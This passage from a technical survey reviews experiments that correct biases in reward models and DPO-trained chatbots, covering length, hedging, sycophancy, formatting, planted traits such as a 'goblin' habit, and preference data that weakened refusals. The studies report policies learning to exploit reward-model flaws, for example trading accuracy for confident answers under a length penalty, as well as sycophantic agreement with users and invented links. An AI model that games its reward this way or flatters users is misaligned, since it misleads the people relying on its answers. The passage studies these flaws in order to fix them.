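This study also trained policies, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses from a chatbot, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, so the patch affected the policy through these labels. The study tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline's and a statistical adjustment removes the advantage of length. A Llama 3 policy won 41.0% of comparisons after training on the original scores and 50.5% after training on the calibrated ones. A Gemma 2 policy improved from 62.8% to 69.5%. The fixed length penalty achieved most of these gains, with win rates of 48.4% for Llama 3 and 67.5% for Gemma 2.

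DPO training also lowered the policies' average on eight standard benchmarks, but calibration made the drop smaller. In one Gemma set-up, the average fell from 63.7 to 58.9 with the original reward scores and to 60.8 with the calibrated ones.

The curve pools responses to all prompts, but a policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt. Suppose essay questions get long answers with high scores, factual questions get short answers with lower scores, and length doesn't affect the score within either group. The curve still rises with length, so subtracting it penalises the longer of two equally good essays.

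In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in five reward models. The reward models scored 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, all written by a small Llama model. Across all responses, calibration cut the average correlation between score and length, again ignoring sign, from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, the average was 0.10 before calibration and 0.12 after it, and the four newer models now favoured shorter responses. On maths problems, calibration had the opposite effect, leaving all five models favouring longer solutions. The share of one model's top-scoring solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

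Fein and colleagues ran the comparison to test their own method. Calibration removes the pooled correlation it targets, but a policy in training can exploit only the correlation within a prompt.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Their own method edits the reward model's internal representation of a response, a vector $h$ of many numbers. Fein and colleagues collect the vectors for two groups of responses that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as long and short correct solutions to the same maths problems. The difference between the group averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction for the feature:

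$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}\rVert}$$

Before the last layer computes a score, the patch removes some or all of the vector's component along this direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

At $\alpha=1$, the edit removes everything along $p$, so it is a null-space projection. To remove several features at once, the researchers first make the features' directions perpendicular to each other.

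If the last layer is linear, with weights $w$, the new score works out as

$$w^{\top}h' = w^{\top}h - \alpha\,(w^{\top}p)\,(p^{\top}h)$$

This has the same form as the added term that Bhalla and colleagues describe. It measures the unwanted feature with $p^{\top}h$, which is computed from the reward model's own activations, so developers don't have to train a separate detector. The formula shows that the method can only remove a bias that lies along a fixed direction.

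Building a direction took about 500 examples for most datasets. The examples came from questions with known answers, so nobody had to label them. Four of the five reward models, three from the Skywork family and one from the research institute AllenAI, were recent and close to the top of a public leaderboard. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

### Newer reward models that penalise long answers

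To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model solve school maths problems many times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, both a little under 200 words on average, and had the model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the longer version. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after the projection.

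| Reward model | Short correct solution, before | After | Long correct solution, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it preferred the right solution 84% of the time when that solution was longer. The projection reduced this to about chance, which better reflects the model's ability in maths.

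The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct solution to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was short, and only 56% of the time when it was long. A policy trained on these scores could learn that a short wrong solution is almost as good as a long right one. The projection closed most of the gap in three of the four models, but the small improvement in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

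Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with and without the curation. Some of the gap could also come from the rewriting, because a model that stretches a solution to almost three times its length may also make it confusing. The projection can't separate these effects from length, since its direction comes from the same kind of rewrites and would capture whatever else they have in common.

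The result still matters for planning a length patch because the usual diagnosis would have been wrong. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the same four models gave higher scores to longer responses, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A team that looked only at those correlations would conclude that its reward model overvalued length. If it then added a length penalty, it would make the model's scoring of long correct solutions even worse.

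### Biases that yield and biases that resist

Projection most clearly succeeded in reducing the reward models' bias against expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models became an average of 22.6 percentage points less likely to prefer it to an incorrect one. After projection, the change ranged from a 1.8-point decrease to a 3.6-point increase, depending on the model.

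But the patch also weakened a preference that developers would want to keep. On maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could judge correctly, it always preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one before the projection, but only 60% of the time afterwards. Training on the patched scores would give a policy much less incentive to state a known answer plainly.

The projection only partly corrected position bias, a preference for answers in a certain place in a list. On multiple-choice maths, it reduced the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across the four positions of the correct answer from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's went from 7.6 to 7.7.

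The strength $\alpha$ sometimes needs tuning for each model. In another test, the researchers attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence on the questions it got right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full projection raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full projection lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it unchanged, so the direction in that model evidently carried useful information as well as bias.

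The method did not cleanly fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement often lowered this rate, but it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, the projection reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. It reduced the share of the model's mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed even more, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

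A linear classifier on the activations had trouble separating agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, which explains this result. For the DeBERTa model, the classifier did no better than chance. The difference depends on whether the user is right, which the reward model has to work out separately for each question.

Fein and colleagues also count a preference for particular models' writing styles as a resistant bias. They measured how typical a response was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the response's score. The correlation was about 0.1 on average, but it reached 0.37 for one combination of reward model and language model. They call the bias resistant because a classifier separated style less easily than length. This evidence is weaker than that for sycophancy, because removing a single direction brought the classifier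 close to chance for most of the reward models.

The projections reduced general accuracy only slightly. Removing the length direction lowered the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing all the directions together also gave 69.3%. The largest loss among the newer models was 1.9 points. The researchers' statistical test ruled out an average loss of 5 points or more, which is a lenient standard because only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

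A patch can also affect training while barely changing accuracy. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction hardly affected accuracy, but the average score gap between good and bad responses shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. The best policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so dividing all the scores by four has the same effect as making $\beta$ four times as large. Unless the developers lowered $\beta$ to compensate, a patch like this would weaken all the reward model's other effects on the policy.

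Fein and colleagues used the patched rewards to pick the best of 64 responses, a mild kind of optimisation that leaves the policy unchanged. On AlpacaEval, they built a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to 293 prompts, and the picks improved for four of the five reward models. The picks got worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B, winning a length-adjusted 46.2% of comparisons with the unpatched model's picks. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points for any of the others.

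### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Projection removes a feature from every score, including those where it should carry some weight. Retraining can in principle teach a reward model when the feature should count. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) retrained four reward models to correct biases towards length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues first measured the biases with pairs of rewritten answers. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to show more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people compared the versions in each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers define a reward model's skew as the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature, and its miscalibration as the share in which it disagrees with the human majority.

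The training data contained some of the same biases. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, raters had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response used a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. The reward models relied on such features far more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and -0.12 with people's.

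To make a corrective example, the researchers took a pair from the original data in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response, and kept the original preference. Nobody had to judge the new pair, because people had already judged the losing response to be worse, and padding or jargon is unlikely to make it better. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the edited data.

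The researchers used between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, compared with about 80,000 in the original training set. They continued training the finished reward models on the new pairs, because mixing them into the old data would have diluted them. For lists and jargon, they also added a small number of ordinary examples. Continued training can weaken what a model learned earlier, so they checked the models' general accuracy too.

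Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,500 pairs covering three biases together, with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The rate at which the model preferred longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. Its preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%, and its preference for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average.

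Length looks less well corrected in a pair-by-pair comparison of the models' choices with people's. Miscalibration fell by 15.1 points for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, but by only 3.6 for length. After retraining, the reward models chose shorter answers more often, but often not in the pairs where people preferred the shorter one. In the run that targeted length alone, the confidence interval for the change in miscalibration ran from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0, so 100 pairs were too few to show any improvement.

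When Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted lists and flattery separately, miscalibration rose slightly, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They call this over-correction, since the original models preferred flattering answers less often than people did and preferred lists about as often. Both increases are small enough to be noise, but they illustrate a problem with training on pairs in which the response with the feature always loses, because such pairs contain no example of a list or a friendly tone that improves an answer. The researchers tested only the reward models and trained no policy.

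### Searching for the biases automatically

All the patches so far require someone to identify the flaw. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest what a reward model is rewarding. The language model reads two responses and their ranking, then proposes a few specific behaviours that might explain the ranking, such as restating details from the user's question.

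Another language model then tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, while changing as little else as possible. The proposal passes if the first score rises and the second falls. He and colleagues used the passes and failures as preference pairs to train the explainer with DPO. For one target reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. About half still failed, so a team should test each proposal before acting on it.

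From 50 pairs of responses scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases: padding, polished or prestigious language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope of the answer, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Some of these are sometimes useful. A numerical range, for example, can make an answer more accurate, so somebody has to decide when it is only there for show. GPT-5.5 helped group and filter the candidates, and the researchers reviewed its work, so a language model influenced in part which of the reward model's preferences counted as flaws.

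He et al. retrained reward models in much the same way as Bharadwaj et al. They used GPT-4o to add one of the suspected biases to the losing response of an existing pair, filtered out rewrites in which the winner was no longer clearly better, and trained the reward model on the rest. Unlike Bharadwaj et al., they also ran a control, retraining each reward model on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge responses.

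| Benchmark | Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RewardHackBench | RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RewardHackBench | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| JudgeBiasBench | RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBiasBench | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
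| JudgeBench | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| JudgeBench | RM-Mistral-7B | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| JudgeBench | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

The control, which used ordinary pairs alone, produced 60% to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench, so most of that improvement had little to do with finding the biases. Targeting mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary pairs accounted for a third or less of the gain in the two older models.

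The newer Skywork model improved by only about a point on either benchmark, perhaps because it started from a higher level and had less to correct. It became slightly worse at resisting sycophantic responses, with its score in the sycophancy category of RewardHackBench falling from 79.5 to 77.1. General ability changed by less than 2 points in either direction. He and colleagues evaluated only the retrained reward models and did not use them to train a policy.

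### Training a policy on a patched reward

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained policies by reinforcement learning on a patched reward and measured features that the patch didn't target. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and used Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five models from the projection experiments, as the reward model. The patch was a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. At each setting they trained four policies with the GRPO algorithm, which compares several responses to the same prompt.

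| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policies became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test and the rate at which the policies gave in to users stayed the same, within statistical error. Policies trained without the penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

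Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. On their account, when a policy can no longer gain reward from length, training still pushes it towards high scores, so it makes more use of other features that raise the score. Confidence is a natural candidate, since penalising length discourages hedging and reward models tend to give unhedged answers higher scores.

The experiment shows that a patch caused a regression, but other explanations could account for it. Hedges take up tokens, so a policy under a length penalty might drop them even if the reward model neither rewarded nor penalised confidence. A shorter answer also leaves less room to work out a fact. The penalty was a fixed amount per token rather than an estimate of this reward model's actual bias. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model already scored long correct maths solutions too low, so the strongest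 penalty may have over-corrected.

The formula for the best policy shows how a patch can change how often a feature appears, even when the patch has no term for that feature. In an invented example, a reference model gives long hedged answers 40% of the time, short confident answers 40%, and long confident and short hedged answers 10% each, so half of its answers are confident. A length patch then divides the probability of every long answer by four. After rescaling, 68% of the answers are confident. If the reference model had given all four kinds of answer equally often, the same patch would have left the confident share at 50%.

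Couplings like this exist in practice. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and been judged at fault by other users. After adjustment for model and prompt, responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour taking the user's side, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

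They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can detect the problem in general. In their construction, only the reference model varies. The reward model, the patch and every measurement on the test responses, including each response's true quality, stay the same. Depending on the reference model, training on the patched reward can succeed cleanly, succeed but cause an unwanted change in another feature, move the bias elsewhere, or over-correct and lower true quality. RewardBench scores fixed responses, so it can't distinguish these outcomes. Developers can distinguish them by comparing the policies trained before and after the patch, as long as they measure true quality and every other unwanted feature that might have changed.

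Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, some for reward models and some for direct methods, and found none that reported all of this evidence. Twelve showed an improved policy but didn't report what happened to other unwanted features, and thirteen didn't measure the policy's quality at all. In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting. These five include post-hoc calibration and null-space projection, where quality fell in tests that picked the best of 64 responses.

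## Experiments that correct a directly trained model

A policy trained with DPO has no separate reward model to recalibrate, but developers can try to correct it without collecting new preference pairs. They can change the loss, the labels or the training prompts, then train again from the reference model on the pairs they already have. In several experiments, this worked well for flaws that the pairs show clearly but poorly for flaws that they barely cover.

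### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues tested their length correction on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, using Anthropic's dialogues and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, winning responses are only slightly longer than losing ones. In the summaries, they average 37.9 tokens, compared with 35.2. After ordinary DPO, the policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ led to longer answers, as the formula for the best policy would suggest. With the correction, answers were only a little longer than the reference model's.

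GPT-4 then compared 256 answers from each policy with the responses people had preferred. The correction slightly raised the win rate in dialogue and slightly lowered it for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, so a similar win rate with much shorter answers probably means quality improved.

A team could also shorten answers by raising $\beta$, but that also limits everything else the policy might learn. In experiments by Park and colleagues, some corrected policies with a small $\beta$ gave answers about as long as those of uncorrected policies with $\beta=0.5$. The corrected policies had higher win rates, by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% for summaries.

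The correction also changed how training progressed. In one dialogue run, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer. The corrected run improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers a little over half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

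But a check on the training data would have missed the flaw. On the training responses, length had little or no correlation with the implicit reward, even after ordinary DPO. On answers written by the trained policies, including the corrected ones, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. Some of this correlation would appear in any policy that has moved away from its reference model. The tokens a policy samples are, on average, more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and the implicit reward sums this difference over the tokens, so it tends to grow with length.

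Later work has modified the loss in other ways. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a modified loss meant to separate the explicit preference for length from the other preferences in the data. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter than those from ordinary DPO, and better overall performance.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an explicit penalty function and may not suit other flaws. They also tested only one size of model.

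### Suppressing a planted trait

Bhalla and colleagues extended loss corrections to traits that a program can't simply count. They first introduced five traits, so they knew what each repair had to remove. The traits were excessive formality, performative cheerfulness, overconfidence, a refusal to take positions on contested questions, and a habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public dataset from AllenAI, and altered about 5% of the data at each of two stages. For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, they rewrote about 87,000 answers to show the trait. For the DPO stage, they had GPT-4.1-mini write 13,680 new pairs in which the winning response showed the trait and the losing one answered the same prompt neutrally. Both stages were necessary in practice because, if the reference model almost never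 shows a trait, DPO can amplify it only with settings that damage the model's other abilities. In the goblin experiment, the model trained on the altered data mentioned goblins in half of its answers on OLMES, a test suite that leans towards logic and problem solving.

Three of the four repairs relied on a direction in the model's activations. The researchers found this direction by comparing responses with and without the trait, much as Fein and colleagues did for reward models. A response scores highly if the activation at any of its tokens points strongly along the direction. On 200 held-out prompts, this score separated responses with and without the trait almost perfectly.

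The first repair was token filtering. The researchers scored every word in the training responses, removed the words whose score passed a threshold, and ran DPO on what was left. This edits the data at a finer grain than dropping whole pairs. (Dropping all the altered pairs would simply have restored the original dataset, so it would not have been much of a test.)

The second was a loss correction, which Bhalla and colleagues call reward shaping. It replaces the token count in Park and colleagues' correction with the trait score $s$, so it adds $\lambda\,s(x,y_w)-\lambda\,s(x,y_l)$ inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss.

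For activation steering, the researchers added a multiple of the trait's direction to the model's activations during training, so that the policy had to learn less of the trait itself. They removed this addition after training.

Inoculation prompting achieves a similar effect with words. During training, the researchers attached an instruction asking for the trait to the winning side of each pair. One such instruction was to use "goblin" three to six times as a metaphor for problems. Bhalla and colleagues credit the technique to two 2025 papers, one led by Tan and the other by Wichers.

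They describe steering and inoculation mathematically as versions of the loss correction. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ be the reference model with the steering or the instruction in place. The trait's score is then how much more likely that change makes a response:

$$A(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The correction replaces $s$ with $A$ in the loss. Suppose the instruction makes an answer full of goblins $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely and leaves the neutral answer's probability unchanged. The difference in $A$ is then 2, which adds 1 inside the sigmoid when $\lambda=0.5$, so the loss gives the label a probability of 73% at the start of training. An instruction that barely changes the reference model's behaviour would leave $A$ near zero, and the correction would have little effect.

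All four repairs reduced the traits substantially compared with uncorrected DPO, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which affect the whole response. The goblin habit lies in specific words, which a filter can target.

The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which trait they had planted, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the altered pairs and the examples for the detector. Developers of a real chatbot first have to find out what the model is learning from their pairs.

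### Predicting what the pairs will teach

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to use the unaltered Dolci pairs to predict the effects of DPO. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as religious language or refusals. The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together and measured how much more often each group appeared in winning responses than in losing ones.

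To find patterns in particular parts of the dataset, they sorted about 247,000 pairs into 512 clusters by the content of both responses. They ignored which response had won, because sorting by the difference between winner and loser would have made the clusters depend on the preferences they were studying. Within each cluster, they checked whether the labels favoured a feature more than in the rest of the dataset, and kept only patterns that had the same direction in two halves of the data.

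They then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes across feature groups ($R^2=0.9$). In a second analysis, which looked for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt, the predictions explained 58% of the variance. Some of those patterns covered only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

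The figures come from prompts in Dolci, so they don't show how well the method would predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. This limitation could matter a good deal, because Park and colleagues found that length behaved quite differently on the training responses and on the policy's own answers.

Even so, the analysis found a serious flaw in Dolci, where some pairs favoured a response that complied with an unsafe request over one that refused it. Jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether a model will help with harmful requests, confirmed that DPO on Dolci had weakened the model's safeguards. The prompt-specific analysis found smaller problems. DPO made the model more likely to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, to write questionable fan fiction, to recognise which benchmark a question came from, and to add links, nearly all of them invented, when a user raised a sensitive subject.

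### Correcting formatting and restoring safeguards

DPO on Dolci also increased the model's use of bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues corrected one of these habits at a time and used text search to count all five in the answers. They scored each correction by how far it returned a habit to its rate before DPO, with 0% meaning no improvement, 100% a full return, and more than 100% an over-correction.

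Token filtering and the loss correction reduced formatting most consistently, generally with little drop in OLMES accuracy, but the results varied a lot with the kind of detector. Most repairs also reduced formatting habits they weren't meant to touch. For example, a linear probe trained to find one habit tended to respond to heavy formatting in general. This side effect may be welcome if a team wants plainer answers, but it is a regression if the team wants less bold text and the same number of tables.

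Sparse autoencoder features were more selective, though they removed less of the target habit. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because the autoencoder splits a habit into narrower features, such as one for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX. A repair that uses only some of those features leaves part of the habit in place.

A good repair to a model's safeguards should make it refuse more harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. DPO had reduced both kinds of refusal, so returning to the earlier model would bring back some unnecessary refusals. The researchers tried to avoid this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model used the Tulu 3 preference dataset instead of Dolci, so Dolci alone wasn't responsible for the problem.

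The loss correction was the only repair that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of other requests. It also kept much of the accuracy gained from DPO. Filtering can stop the policy from learning from bad pairs, but it doesn't train the policy in the opposite direction. With a loss correction, developers can strengthen the safeguards by raising $\lambda$ beyond what is needed to cancel the flaw.

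Steering worked less well at first. When the researchers steered the winning responses towards refusal, the trained model then responded less to the same refusal direction, apparently because training had changed other weights to counteract the steering. Results improved when they steered the losing responses instead, since those contained the refusals that the model was being trained to avoid. Inoculation prompting, which had worked on planted traits, gave no consistent improvement on this flaw and often none at all, so they left it out of the reported results.

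### Behaviour that the pairs barely cover

Corrections were much less reliable for the four prompt-specific problems. When Bhalla and colleagues took the best repair for each, all four behaviours became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Choosing the best of several repairs also tends to overstate the improvement a team could expect from one chosen in advance.

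Correction is difficult partly because filtering preference pairs can't remove a behaviour that the reference model already has. In the fan fiction experiment, the researchers used a text search to filter out the relevant pairs, but DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They found a larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. The reference model had probably learned the behaviour from those examples, and other DPO pairs about fiction could then have strengthened it.

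Sycophancy was hard to correct for a related reason. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, which changed the rate only slightly. A stronger loss correction returned sycophancy to roughly its pre-DPO level but no lower, and the largest values of $\lambda$ reduced accuracy on OLMES.

This result differs from the one for refusals, which the same kind of correction had strengthened beyond what the data taught. The correction depends on the term $\lambda\,s(x,y_w)-\lambda\,s(x,y_l)$, which is zero when both responses in a pair are equally sycophantic, however large $\lambda$ is. Dolci contained few clearly sycophantic responses outside the physics prompts, so the term was close to zero for most pairs. A larger $\lambda$ would mainly magnify small errors in the detector.

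An explicit reward model avoids this limit because reinforcement learning samples new responses, some of which will be more sycophantic than others. The patch can then act on the difference, provided the detector can identify sycophancy.

When the pairs do contain a clear contrast, the correction can adjust a trait fairly smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues reversed the correction's sign to make a model more playful. Playfulness rose steadily with $\lambda$, but accuracy on OLMES fell roughly in proportion.

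### Changing the old labels

Developers can also keep the responses and reverse the labels. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this to repair data from LMArena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

Their method starts from text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a response. They subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A language model then described each resulting feature in words. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Some of the effects were large, and they varied between datasets:

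| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| Anthropic dialogues | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| Anthropic dialogues | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
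| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points | 18% |

The LMArena refusals were often correct refusals of toxic requests, and the winning response often contained the unsafe material. Movva and colleagues took the pairs in which this contrast was strongest and swapped the winner and the loser. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on RewardBench 2.

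The reward model initially picked the best response on 8.9% of the safety questions. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised its accuracy on these questions to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

This is a large improvement for a repair that needed no new votes, though the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues did not train a policy. A team could use the same edited pairs for DPO, but Razin and colleagues' results suggest that an implicit reward might not generalise from them in the same way.

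Reversing a label shifts the balance between two features twice as much as deleting the pair, because it takes a win from one feature and gives it to the other. In the earlier length example, a team could restore the balance by reversing $0.12n$ labels instead of deleting $0.24n$ pairs. Reversal can also go further than deletion and teach the opposite preference, which is useful for safeguards but makes over-correction easier.

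Reversing labels also replaces the raters' choices with the developers' own. Few people would object when raters voted for illegal or toxic content, but overriding their votes on formatting is harder to justify. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, raters generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Reversing labels to discourage lists would override the preference of most raters, and reversing them to encourage lists would make things worse for the minority.

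### Training on new pairs in rounds

The planted traits give some idea of how many targeted pairs it takes to change a policy. The 13,680 pairs were only about 5% of the DPO data, but the preferred response always had the trait, as in the one-sided pairs of the dilution example. The altered data at the earlier stage also contributed to the change. A team trying to make a chatbot less wordy might depend less on that stage, because the reference model can already write short answers.

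Developers often collect new pairs in rounds, with the current policy generating the responses. This narrows the gap that Park and colleagues found between training responses and a policy's own answers. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) combines these rounds with the length correction. In each round, the latest policy trains on a new set of synthetic pairs, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.

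Updating the reference model makes it harder to undo length gained in earlier rounds. The correction cancels the preference for length in the new pairs, but any length the policy gained earlier is now part of the reference model. To remove it, the team would have to over-correct or return to an earlier reference model.

Corrections in these rounds can also be weak. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two of them over four rounds. The first, the length-corrected DPO loss, shortened responses by only about 6%. The second subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores before using them to label the new pairs. The researchers chose the penalty that worked best in the first round and kept it for the rest. With this penalty, responses became only slightly shorter, and performance fell.

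Those two corrections were baselines for the paper's own method, and the researchers chose the strength of each correction in the first round only. Retuning them every round might give better results. The paper's method identifies the features that matter in the original human preferences and assigns them to new prompts, so that later rounds keep the same mix of preferences. In all of these experiments the new labels were synthetic, so the results are better evidence about fresh responses than about fresh human judgements.

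New pairs can also introduce flaws, depending on where the responses come from. A cheap way to make pairs is to take the winning response from a stronger model and the losing one from a weaker model. AllenAI built part of Dolci this way. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) points out that with only two models, every difference in their habits helps predict which response won.

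Suppose the stronger model uses headings in 60% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, independently of each other. Among pairs where only one response has headings, the response with headings wins 78% of the time, even if headings add nothing to quality. Collecting more pairs would only help the policy learn this pattern more precisely.

An average over the whole dataset may hide the problem. The stronger model could use more headings than the weaker one in maths and fewer in conversation, so the differences cancel out. The policy could still learn to add headings in maths and avoid them elsewhere. Developers would need to compare winning and losing responses separately for each kind of prompt, or draw responses from more models.

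Choosing which pairs to label can also save effort. Movva and colleagues tested this on individual raters' preferences for paragraphs or lists, using between 1 and 16 conversations from each rater. When they had only a few conversations, they predicted a rater's later choices better by selecting pairs that differed strongly in format than by selecting pairs at random. Accuracy improved by at most about one percentage point on their measure, but raters would have had to judge fewer irrelevant pairs.

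### Flaws that need new human judgement

If developers can score the unwanted feature and have pairs that differ in it, they can usually try a loss correction or a data edit first. They need new judgements when nobody can score the feature reliably, as is likely with flattery. Praise for a user's essay may be deserved, and a praise detector can't separate deserved praise from flattery, so people need to read the essay and compare an honest response with a flattering one.

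Developers can sometimes correct even a directly trained model without labels from human raters. For a factual question with a known answer, they can write one response that accepts the user's mistake and another that corrects it, and label the pair themselves. They need raters when the better response is a matter of judgement, such as how much reassurance to give someone who is upset about a mistake.

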